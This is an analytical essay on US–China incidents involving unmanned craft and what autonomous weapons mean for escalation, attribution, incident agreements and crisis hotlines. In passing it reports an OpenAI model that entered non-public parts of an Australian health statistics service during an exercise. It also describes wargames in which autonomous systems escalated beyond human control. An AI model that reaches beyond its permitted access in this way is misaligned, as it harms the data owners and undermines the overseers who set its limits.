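Comparing three cases can't isolate the effect of publicity when the cases also differ in place, timing, politics and ownership. The balloon's location over the United States explains the stronger American reaction at least as well as its visibility does. A foreign craft flying over the homeland violates sovereignty and is also close enough for voters to notice, so location and visibility will usually occur together as causes.

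The earlier balloons only partly separate the effect of publicity from that of the airspace violation, because they do not show how officials would have responded to an overflight that they detected and kept secret. In 2023 Biden authorised the shootdown the day before the Pentagon announced the balloon's presence. He probably already expected the balloon to become public, but the decision suggests that the violation itself mattered to him.

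Incidents far from home partly test this view. The Seasats footage of a Chinese destroyer in 2026 attracted attention but did not lead to a seizure or collision, so publicity is not enough to cause a crisis. Iran destroyed the Global Hawk thousands of miles from the United States in 2019, and the United States nearly launched strikes in response, so a crisis does not require a homeland overflight.

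How much governments publicize a dispute may also depend on how they want it to develop. The Asia Society compares two border crises between China and India. During a 72-day standoff in 2017, in which nobody died, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements. After deadly clashes in 2020, it tried to keep the public from learning much. If governments stay quiet when they want to settle, quiet disputes will end sooner even if publicity has no effect of its own. In 2016, Washington and Beijing may have said little about their talks because they were already close to an agreement.

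The evidence for this view is weaker for war than for diplomatic damage. Public anger probably contributed to the cancellation of a visit in 2023, but neither government attacked the other's forces. David Sacks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations just after the shootdown, expected the incident to fade without escalating further. He was more worried that similar pressure during a crisis over Taiwan would push leaders of both countries to act quickly and forcefully to protect themselves politically.

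The missing crew may still explain part of the restraint in 2016 and 2023, although Hainan shows that governments can also avoid fighting after a death. To separate the causes, researchers could describe the same incident to different groups, varying only whether a pilot died, whether the public saw the incident and whether the craft's purpose was clear. Experiments so far have tested the first two factors separately, in different countries and with different scenarios, so their results don't show which matters more.

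## Whether autonomy makes these cases poor precedents

People made every hostile decision in the glider and balloon incidents. Chinese sailors took the glider from the water, and an American pilot fired the missile that brought down the balloon. Neither machine injured anyone. A more capable autonomous system could ram a ship or open fire without an order, and it could kill the other side's crew. The two incidents may therefore be poor guides to a crisis over such a system, whichever of the three views explains them best.

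### The machine as victim and as offender

People took the glider and destroyed the balloon, so in that sense the machines were the victims. A machine is the offender if it causes the harm, whether or not anyone is to blame.

A government deciding whether to retaliate for the loss of a drone has lost only property. But if an unmanned system harms another country's forces, that country's government decides whether to retaliate, and it may have lost sailors. Remote-controlled restraint is a claim about how governments respond to losing their own drones, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from a government whose forces were harmed by someone else's.

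The people who seized the glider and shot down the balloon also had time to reconsider. The *Bowditch* radioed ASR-510 repeatedly, and three days passed between Biden's authorisation and the shot. An autonomous weapon may act before anyone can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes how, as combat gets faster, a human supervisor who can override a weapon that picks its own targets may become a liability, because the time to decide is too short for any person. Its example is the Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships already carry as a last-ditch defence.

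Leaders might also have to decide faster than anyone did in 2016 or 2023. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A collision at sea would usually allow more time.

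An incident that begins with people interfering with a machine can also end with the machine harming them. The glider seized in 2016 was small and posed no danger to the sailors who lifted it out of the water. If sailors tried to seize a large autonomous vessel and its software made it turn sharply to avoid them, it might crush their boat. Crews would be in more danger if they had concluded from the 2016 seizure that unmanned craft are safe to take.

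### Why a malfunction is hard to prove

If an autonomous system killed someone, its owner might not know why, and a rival would see the same attack whatever the cause. A sensor could have failed, the system could have worked as its engineers intended but misjudged a situation they had not foreseen, or an officer could have given it looser rules than the government wanted.

The owner would hold most of the evidence, including records of what the system had detected and what orders it had. A rival would have reason to distrust those records, since the owner could alter them. The owner might also refuse to share them, because they could reveal how the system identifies a threat and how to deceive it. Even complete records might not explain why the system acted as it did, because much modern AI learns its behaviour from examples, and there may be no written rule that an engineer can identify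 as the cause of a decision.

The balloon was easier to investigate than an autonomous vessel would be, because experts could tell from the wreckage that its sensors had stayed off over the continental United States. Investigators might similarly learn from a recovered computer what the vessel had detected, but they would also have to explain why its software selected one manoeuvre over another.

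*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning that an accident would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if a rival mistook it for aggression. It adds that trust suffers when the owner cannot guarantee that the failure won't happen again. A navy can replace a captain who exceeds his orders, but every vessel running the same software may have the same fault. Withdrawing all of them would make the owner's explanation more believable, since a government that had attacked on purpose would probably not give up the weapon right after using it. But withdrawing them during a crisis could leave the owner's fleet short of defences.

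A rival might also suspect that the government had ordered the attack and was using the software as an excuse. The United States and China had a similar argument about a human error in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed outdated maps, apologised and paid compensation, but Beijing never accepted the explanation. In that case American officials could at least reconstruct how their own staff had chosen the target.

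The glider and balloon incidents both raised doubts about who had authorised them. It is still unclear whether ASR-510's captain acted on orders, and American officials told Congress that Xi may not have known about the balloon. This doubt was useful because Washington could take the glider back without deciding whether Beijing had ordered the seizure, and could resume talks with Xi without holding him personally responsible for the balloon.

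Uncertainty about intent is not new, but two things that made it tolerable in these incidents could be missing in the next one. Nobody died, so neither public demanded to know who was responsible. Beijing could also find out what had happened by questioning the ship's captain and the balloon's operators, whereas a government might never learn why its own autonomous system acted as it did.

### RAND's wargame on machine-speed escalation

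In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a conflict. In the scenario, which Wong described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

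In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. The report concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals between rivals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict. For example, a human officer might recognise that a ship has slowed down to avoid a fight, while software that classifies threats by distance and heading might not.

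The players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that had loosened its control to frighten a rival could not easily blame a malfunction afterwards. Governments may still find the tactic tempting, since experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that automating a nuclear threat can make it more credible precisely because people have less control.

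Another result supports the older precedents. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But the fighting in the game later killed people, and Wong said of the first deaths, "It was a different game after that." The players still treated deaths differently from the loss of machines, even though every side had autonomous systems.

RAND called the study exploratory, and a single wargame can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. The researchers also filled the scenario with autonomous forces and set out to study their speed. The result is a good reason to test such systems for escalation before deploying them, but it doesn't show that autonomous forces escalate more often than crewed ones.

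### A simulated misfire near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a game in which a machine caused the incident. They recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president during an imagined crisis in 2026.

In the first part, Chinese maritime militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The group's commander asks to use a new AI system that links the ships' defences, ranks targets and can fire with or without human approval. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, while others read 95 to 99 per cent. The researchers also varied how well trained the crew was on the system. The teams then recommended rules for its use.

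In the second part, the president has authorised the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of encounters, an American destroyer in the system fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Every team read in its briefing that the system had not performed as intended. Some teams also read that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while others read that Beijing had expressed outrage but called for calm.

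China's behaviour affected how the teams responded to the crisis, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on the teams' recommendations. This is surprising because the less accurate system would misjudge 15 to 30 of every 100 encounters and the better one between 1 and 5, although not every misjudgement would lead to a shot. With 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little reason to expect that officials will keep an unreliable system out of a tense standoff.

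The teams' earlier choices also predicted their later ones. Those that had chosen aggressive options before the misfire had a 94 per cent chance of choosing aggressive ones after it, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had chosen de-escalatory options. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive.

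The exercise's main limitation as evidence about retaliation is that every team played the American side and knew the misfire was unintended. A Chinese team would have had to rely on Washington's assurance that it was.

Payne built that uncertainty into a simulation, although the players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each player announced an intention and privately chose an action. Occasionally the program substituted a more escalatory action, and only the affected player was told that this was an accident. Payne was testing whether players could explain an accident and whether their rivals could tell it from deliberate aggression. One model wrote that a rival's mismatched signals suggested either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and that it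 should assume deception.

A single remark is little evidence of how often AI models would misread an accident, and even less of how human leaders would, since they can call each other and often have reasons to explain themselves. The risk matters more if leaders rely on similar models for advice. According to Samotin (2026), the United States has used AI decision aids in its war against Iran, and one concern is that officers will trust such systems too much. An American or Chinese adviser who asked a model to interpret a rival's accident might get a confident but wrong answer.

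### Who people would blame

There is little direct evidence on whether people retaliate differently when an autonomous system caused the harm. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg noted in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) that relatively little research had examined how AI affects military decisions, and Samotin still described the evidence as limited in 2026.

A civilian experiment gives some idea of how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read that a user had told an AI system to make money and that the system had done so by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame and how much each had caused the harm. Of their explanations, 26 per cent mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy.

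If people reacted the same way to a military accident, they might direct some of their anger at the machine instead of the government that sent it. But the user in the experiment was a private person who had asked for something harmless. A navy that sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters takes a more obvious risk, and the victims' government would have strong reason to point that out.

In a 2016 experiment by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, Americans became more willing to use force after a Chinese pilot's dangerous flying killed an American, but not after a storm did. Nobody knows whether people would see a fatal software failure as more like the storm or the reckless pilot. The pilot seems the closer comparison, because a government chose to deploy the software.

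Public distrust of autonomous weapons could make this worse. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey in nine countries, including the United States and China. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country, and removing human control reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. But average support for autonomous lethal force fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, so most of these publics were wary of such weapons without rejecting them. The survey also measured attitudes to using the weapons, not the wish to punish a country whose weapon had gone wrong.

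### Why the precedents may still apply

Autonomy may change how an incident begins, but governments will still choose how to respond. A leader who learns that a foreign machine has killed two sailors must still consider the risk of war, as Nixon did after North Korea shot down the EC-121. In Lamparth's game, the teams paid more attention to China's actions than to the weapon's reliability, and politics may also matter more than software in a real crisis.

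Autonomous craft will also often be the targets. Navies can seize, jam or ram them, and the owner of a lost survey drone has little reason to care whether it was steering itself. The glider's seizure is a good precedent for such cases.

Publicity should also work in much the same way. Video of a sinking boat would pressure leaders whether a person or a program had steered the other vessel. The type of weapon may not much affect public opinion. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in an imagined scenario. Moral arguments influenced them most. However, the scenario involved starting an intervention, not answering an attack.

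The balloon flight also shows how an incident can make a military quicker to fire, regardless of what the machine involved can do. In the weeks afterward, the United States became more alert to slow craft and shot down three probably harmless objects in three days. After a fatal accident with an autonomous vessel, the other side's captains might be equally quick to fire on the next one.

These arguments are strongest for the days and weeks after an incident, when leaders have taken charge. They are much weaker for the first minutes, particularly if autonomous systems on both sides are responding to each other. The glider and the balloon provide no evidence about that situation, because neither could respond to an attack.

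### Systems now in service

An unarmed vessel can cause a fatal collision, and both countries already operate unmanned craft in disputed waters. The US Navy set up Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in May 2024. A photo caption in Hudson Institute's *Understanding the China Challenge in the South China Sea* identifies the squadron's boats as Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, but describes them as operating remotely on the day of the photo. In June 2026 a commercial sea drone, the Lightfish, came close enough to a Chinese destroyer to film it.

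Future crises may involve larger unmanned forces. The Belfer Center expects Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field large numbers of autonomous drones, to encourage China to build more of its own. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a wargame on long-range autonomous underwater vehicles in a conflict over Taiwan. The vehicles showed promise for surveillance before the fighting and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. CNAS (2024) has studied the risk that such deployments will cause inadvertent escalation between the United States and China. Breaking Defense describes a related exercise in which both countries sent large unmanned forces into a South China Sea crisis.

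A report released in June 2026 claims that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that this would be the first publicly reported case if confirmed, although the 2021 United Nations report on Libya had described something similar. The Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked enemy soldiers in a war, as their operators intended, so the case differs politically from an unintended killing in peacetime.

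### A hypothetical collision

In a hypothetical case, an autonomous US Navy survey vessel is mapping the seabed in a part of the Philippines' EEZ that China claims. A Chinese coast guard cutter crosses its path to make it stop. The survey vessel's software, which chooses its own manoeuvres to avoid other ships, turns the vessel the wrong way. The vessel hits the cutter and kills two Chinese sailors. The cutter's crew tows the damaged vessel to a Chinese port. Washington says the software malfunctioned, while Beijing says the Americans rammed its ship.

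| View | Prediction | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a machine is easier to contain | Washington does not retaliate for its vessel, but China responds as it would to losing a crew | The two sailors survive, or China's response kills an American |
| Unmanned craft invite more incidents | More collisions follow, because both navies take greater risks around machines | A crewed survey ship would have made the same voyage, or the cutter would have come just as close to one |
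| Publicity and unclear purpose matter more | The dispute grows if the public sees the collision before the governments have agreed on an explanation | No video appears, or both governments accept a vague statement about blame |
| Autonomy makes the precedents unreliable | Beijing rejects the claim of a malfunction, and another clash may occur before anyone can test it | Records show that a person was steering, or China's own examination finds the fault |

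The theory of remote-controlled restraint explains why Washington would probably accept the loss of its vessel, but not how Beijing would respond to Chinese deaths. Most of the American officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey wanted a military response when a rival had killed a pilot. If Chinese officials believed the collision was an accident, they might react less strongly than those officers did to a deliberate shootdown. China could also retaliate without killing anyone, by seizing or sinking other American drones.

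A few fatal collisions could greatly reduce the number of incidents at which drones stop being safer than crewed aircraft. In the earlier invented example, each drone incident had a 0.5 per cent chance of escalating, and drones were safer up to 40 incidents a year. Suppose that one drone incident in 20 kills someone, and that a fatal incident has a 10 per cent chance of escalating. The average risk per incident is then 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1 per cent. This is nearly double the original risk, and it cuts the break-even point to about 20 incidents a year.

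The third view depends heavily on what Beijing wants. It could show the damaged cutter on television and hold public funerals, or say little, as it did after its deadly border clash with India in 2020. The vessel's purpose would be clearer than the balloon's, since Washington could admit it was a survey craft, but Chinese officers would probably see a seabed survey as preparation for submarine warfare.

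The 2001 Hainan collision is a closer precedent than the glider or the balloon, because it killed a Chinese pilot and the two governments disagreed about who was at fault. But China was holding the American crew, so Washington had a strong reason to settle quickly. In the hypothetical case, China would hold only a damaged vessel. With no American crew involved, there would be one less source of danger but also much less pressure to settle.

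Washington would also have to decide whether to keep its other survey vessels at sea. If they ran the same software, a Chinese captain could reasonably treat the next one as a danger to his crew, whether or not he believed the first had malfunctioned.

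## Whether communication lines and agreed rules would work

After a fatal collision like this one, Washington would want to explain itself to Beijing within hours. In December 2016, the two governments used military and diplomatic channels to arrange the glider's return within days. But in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

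### The call that China declined

On 4 February, just after the F-22 had shot down the balloon, Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister. China refused, and the Pentagon disclosed the refusal three days later. On 9 February the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the United States had attacked a civilian airship and so had failed to create the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

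China had been cutting military contacts since August 2022, so the shootdown may have been less of a turning point than Tan suggested. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that month, China cancelled talks between regional commanders and between defence policy officials, and suspended meetings on safety at sea. Austin and Wei still met in Cambodia in November. China may therefore have refused the call because it withholds military contact as a punishment, knowing that the United States values it.

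Another explanation for China's reluctance to use crisis lines is that it doesn't want American forces to feel too safe. Chinese strategists have compared a reliable crisis line to a seat belt that encourages reckless driving, because it might make the United States more willing to send ships and aircraft close to China. That argument doesn't explain the balloon incident well, because the balloon was a Chinese craft in American airspace.

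Wei may also have had nothing to say, because China's defence minister does not command its forces and could hardly have discussed the balloon before the Communist Party's leaders had settled on a position. American officials believed that Beijing was still trying to find out what had happened. Washington had also struggled to reach Chinese officials in the first hours after the Hainan collision in 2001. A call between defence ministers would also have been awkward while China was insisting that the balloon was civilian.

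Slow decision-making could explain a silence of a day or two, but later refusals look more like punishment. In June 2023 Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin in Singapore while American sanctions on Li remained in force. In November 2024 the next minister, Dong Jun, refused to meet him in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

Diplomats kept talking throughout the balloon incident. Blinken told Wang Yi by phone on 3 February 2023 that he was postponing his visit, China protested through the American embassy, and the two men met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. China's refusal to take Austin's call probably did little damage, because the balloon was already in the sea when he asked to talk, whereas in 2016 the two sides had to arrange the drone's return. The refusal matters more as a warning that military calls might also go unanswered in a faster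 crisis. The American and Russian defence ministers, by contrast, spoke the day after the Reaper collision, even during the war in Ukraine.

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks. The two countries' most senior generals spoke by video that December, and their defence ministers did so in April 2024. The American commander in the Pacific did not speak to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, until September 2024.

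### What the existing rules cover

In April 2014, 21 countries with navies in the Pacific, including the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Under the voluntary code, naval ships should keep a safe distance, say who they are and what they intend, and avoid threatening acts such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at another ship.

The code uses the Law of the Sea Convention's definition of a warship, which requires a crew. It also covers naval auxiliaries, which it defines by who owns and uses them, so a large unmanned vessel belonging to a navy might qualify. A 60-kilogram glider is much less likely to qualify. The code's advice also assumes that somebody on each ship can answer the radio.

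A US–China memorandum signed in November 2014 applies similar rules to the two militaries, and in 2015 the governments added an annex on encounters between aircraft. The memorandum has no separate rules for unmanned craft. A remote pilot could follow most of its guidance, but an autonomous system would need that guidance written into its software.

These rules would have done little to protect the glider. They deal mainly with collisions and threatening behaviour, and in 2016 ASR-510 threatened nobody and acknowledged the American radio calls. Its crew could take the glider while following most of the guidance. The rules also apply only to navies, not to coast guards or maritime militia, whose ships are among the most likely to meet an unmanned craft. They would not cover the Chinese cutter in the imagined collision.

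The two militaries discuss such encounters under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. The Pentagon said it would use this agreement to follow up the glider seizure. The most recent meeting was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed how each had carried out the 2014 memorandum over the year and exchanged ideas for the 2027 talks. The brief report does not mention unmanned craft.

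The record of the 2014 rules suggests they help only when both governments want them to. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across an American destroyer's path in the Taiwan Strait, passing within about 150 yards. The Pentagon reported far fewer risky intercepts after late 2023. The rules had not changed, but relations had improved, and Chinese commanders had probably received different instructions.

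### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had worked on the earlier CNAS drone survey, proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Its rules would cover autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Horowitz and Scharre hoped it would reduce both accidental escalation and doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did.

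Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters. In May 1967, for example, Soviet warships had collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* on two consecutive days. The 1972 agreement did not limit the size of either navy or keep them apart. It required each side to:

- obey the international collision rules, and keep clear enough when shadowing a ship to avoid hindering it;
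- refrain from simulated attacks, from launching objects towards passing ships and from shining searchlights on their bridges;
- use agreed signals to show what a ship was about to do;
- warn mariners and pilots, usually three to five days ahead, of dangerous activities on the high seas;
- exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and review the agreement every year.

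Naval officers ran the annual reviews and kept them fairly private, so they could discuss a near miss without turning it into a public dispute. The reviews continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, whereas China suspended maritime talks in 2022.

An agreement for autonomous systems would have to turn such rules into instructions that software can follow. A captain understands what a simulated attack is, but an engineer would have to specify what speed, distance and heading make an approach look like one. Both governments would then need some confidence that the other's vessels behaved as promised, but each would also have reason to keep its own vessels' exact behaviour secret. If the Chinese navy knew that an American vessel always turned away at 500 metres, its ships could herd that vessel wherever they liked.

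Horowitz and Scharre also considered putting marks on systems to show how autonomous they are, and keeping autonomous systems out of some areas. A captain could learn from such a mark that nobody aboard will see a warning gesture, but might also conclude that the craft is safe to steal.

Copying the 1972 text, which has no rule about taking another navy's equipment, would not have protected the glider. A new agreement could require a crew to radio before touching an unmanned craft, leave it alone once its owner answers, and return it immediately if they have already picked it up. The American crew did call, so ASR-510 would plainly have broken such a rule. Clear instructions might have stopped the captain if he was acting on his own. If Beijing ordered the seizure, the rule might not have prevented it, but China could not easily have presented the seizure as a routine safety measure.

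The balloon is a harder case because it was barely autonomous and an agreement modelled on the 1972 one would cover international waters and airspace, not the airspace over Montana. It would help to add a duty to warn another government when a craft strays towards its territory. A Chinese warning before 28 January would have given the two governments several days to talk before people in Billings saw the balloon. But the people tracking it would have had to report the problem to someone with authority to call Washington, and Chinese leaders may not have known about the flight.

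Persuading Beijing to sign may be harder than writing the software rules. American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world, so both navies stood to gain from safer encounters. But American ships and aircraft operate close to China far more often than Chinese ones do near the United States, and Beijing objects to American surveys and reconnaissance even when they are safe. An agreement on how American survey drones should operate off China's coast could look like permission for them to be there.

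### Commitments since 2024

The two governments have made several statements about AI and crisis communication since 2024. Most are promises to talk or to set something up, and one of the most widely reported is based on an official's remarks.

| Date | Step | Form | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statement after a meeting between Biden and Xi | In place, with no means of verification |
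| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments | Channel still planned on 10 November |
| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communication | Written promise to sign one | Still under negotiation in mid-November |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations that use AI | Remarks by the US treasury secretary | Neither government has explained how it would work |

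In the 2024 statement, the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This resembles another of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals, which calls for strict human control over nuclear launches. The statement doesn't cover conventional weapons, and it would not apply to a survey vessel that hit a cutter.

The incident channel came out of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Shortly before the visit, American officials proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI-related security incidents. The White House then announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council used almost the same sentence but wrote "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments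 published the commitment, so neither can easily deny making it, but neither said in its statement how the channel would operate.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these steps have no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI development. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures. By that standard, the channel can be worthwhile without limiting anyone's weapons, but it must exist and carry messages.

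In November it was unclear whether the US–China AI incident channel could work. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they should report or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel.

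The channel may also be the wrong one for an accident at sea. Bessent said it was for serious incidents involving a country's AI models. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese military network, Washington might use the channel to say nobody had ordered an attack. A navy drone that rams a ship is also an AI incident, but naval officers would know more about it than treasury officials would. Unless the governments decide beforehand which office should call, they could lose hours or send conflicting messages.

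A separate military agreement could settle that. In September the two militaries promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's one-page account of the summit gave few details.

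Officials from the two militaries then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the meeting was the fourth of its kind and had also covered how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026) reported. In mid-November, sources told the South China Morning Post that divisions within the American administration were slowing work on the memorandum, which negotiators hoped to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen (relayed in Tserkovny, *The US and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, 2026). If the report is right, there are obstacles to an agreement in Washington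 as well as Beijing.

Experts outside government have tried to go further. In September 2026, the American and Chinese security specialists who had warned that leaders might have only minutes to judge an AI incident also proposed safeguards modelled on those for nuclear weapons. The proposals may give officials a starting point, but they do not bind either government.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

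Taken literally, the broader version of the promise would restrict the US Navy's automatic Phalanx guns, so the narrower version is probably closer to what Washington meant. But the narrower version covers only the launch of major operations. It would leave out the small incidents most likely to start a crisis, such as an autonomous vessel turning the wrong way or a drone firing at a patrol boat.

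Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how this agreement would work, according to the full headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent was recounting a conversation between two other people, and his remarks contain no precise rule for a Chinese officer to follow.

### Whether a warning would be answered and believed

Supporters of these channels argue that an early warning would let both governments treat an accident as unintentional. If Washington told Beijing privately that an American vessel had malfunctioned, Chinese leaders could tell nearby captains to hold fire and choose their public words before video of the collision spread. They would need enough reason to wait, even if they did not fully accept the American explanation. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026),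 a Chinese military expert similarly said that regular contact could reduce miscalculation and stop unexpected incidents from escalating.

A 2022 incident between India and Pakistan gives some support to this view. On 9 March India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use the hotline between the two militaries to warn Pakistan, which announced the intrusion the next day. India then blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan called the explanation inadequate and asked for a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three air force officers. A late and disputed explanation was enough in that case, though the missile was unarmed and killed nobody. The case also shows that a government may not use a working hotline.

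A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. A warning delivered to a ministry in Beijing would do little for a captain in the South China Sea unless somebody passed it on quickly.

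Sceptics doubt that the United States and China would agree on what a warning meant. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share neither criteria for when an incident deserves notice nor an understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical failure could still look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow it.

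Distrust is a serious problem because a government that attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think that 20 out of 100 such collisions would be accidents and 80 would be deliberate. They expect Washington to report an accident in 19 of the 20 accidental cases, but also in 48 of the 80 deliberate ones. Only 19 of those 67 reports would be true, so a report would raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident from 20 per cent to just 28 per cent.

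The officials would learn more from an action that required Washington to give something up. Suppose Washington would withdraw every vessel running the same software after 12 of the 20 real accidents, but after only 4 of the 80 deliberate collisions. A withdrawal would then raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident to 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning shows why a message may matter less than what the sender does next.

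The sceptics are therefore more convincing about a notice sent on its own after a deadly incident, and the optimists are more convincing about incidents in which nobody dies and both governments want a way out. A communication line would not help much if two autonomous systems started firing at each other, because the fighting could be over before officials spoke. Rules built into the systems beforehand would be more useful in that case.

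China would still decide for political reasons whether to answer a call. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour, and the United States and China could easily do something similar. Such tests would show that the equipment worked and someone was on duty. But in February 2023, the Pentagon's request for a call did reach Beijing, which turned it down.
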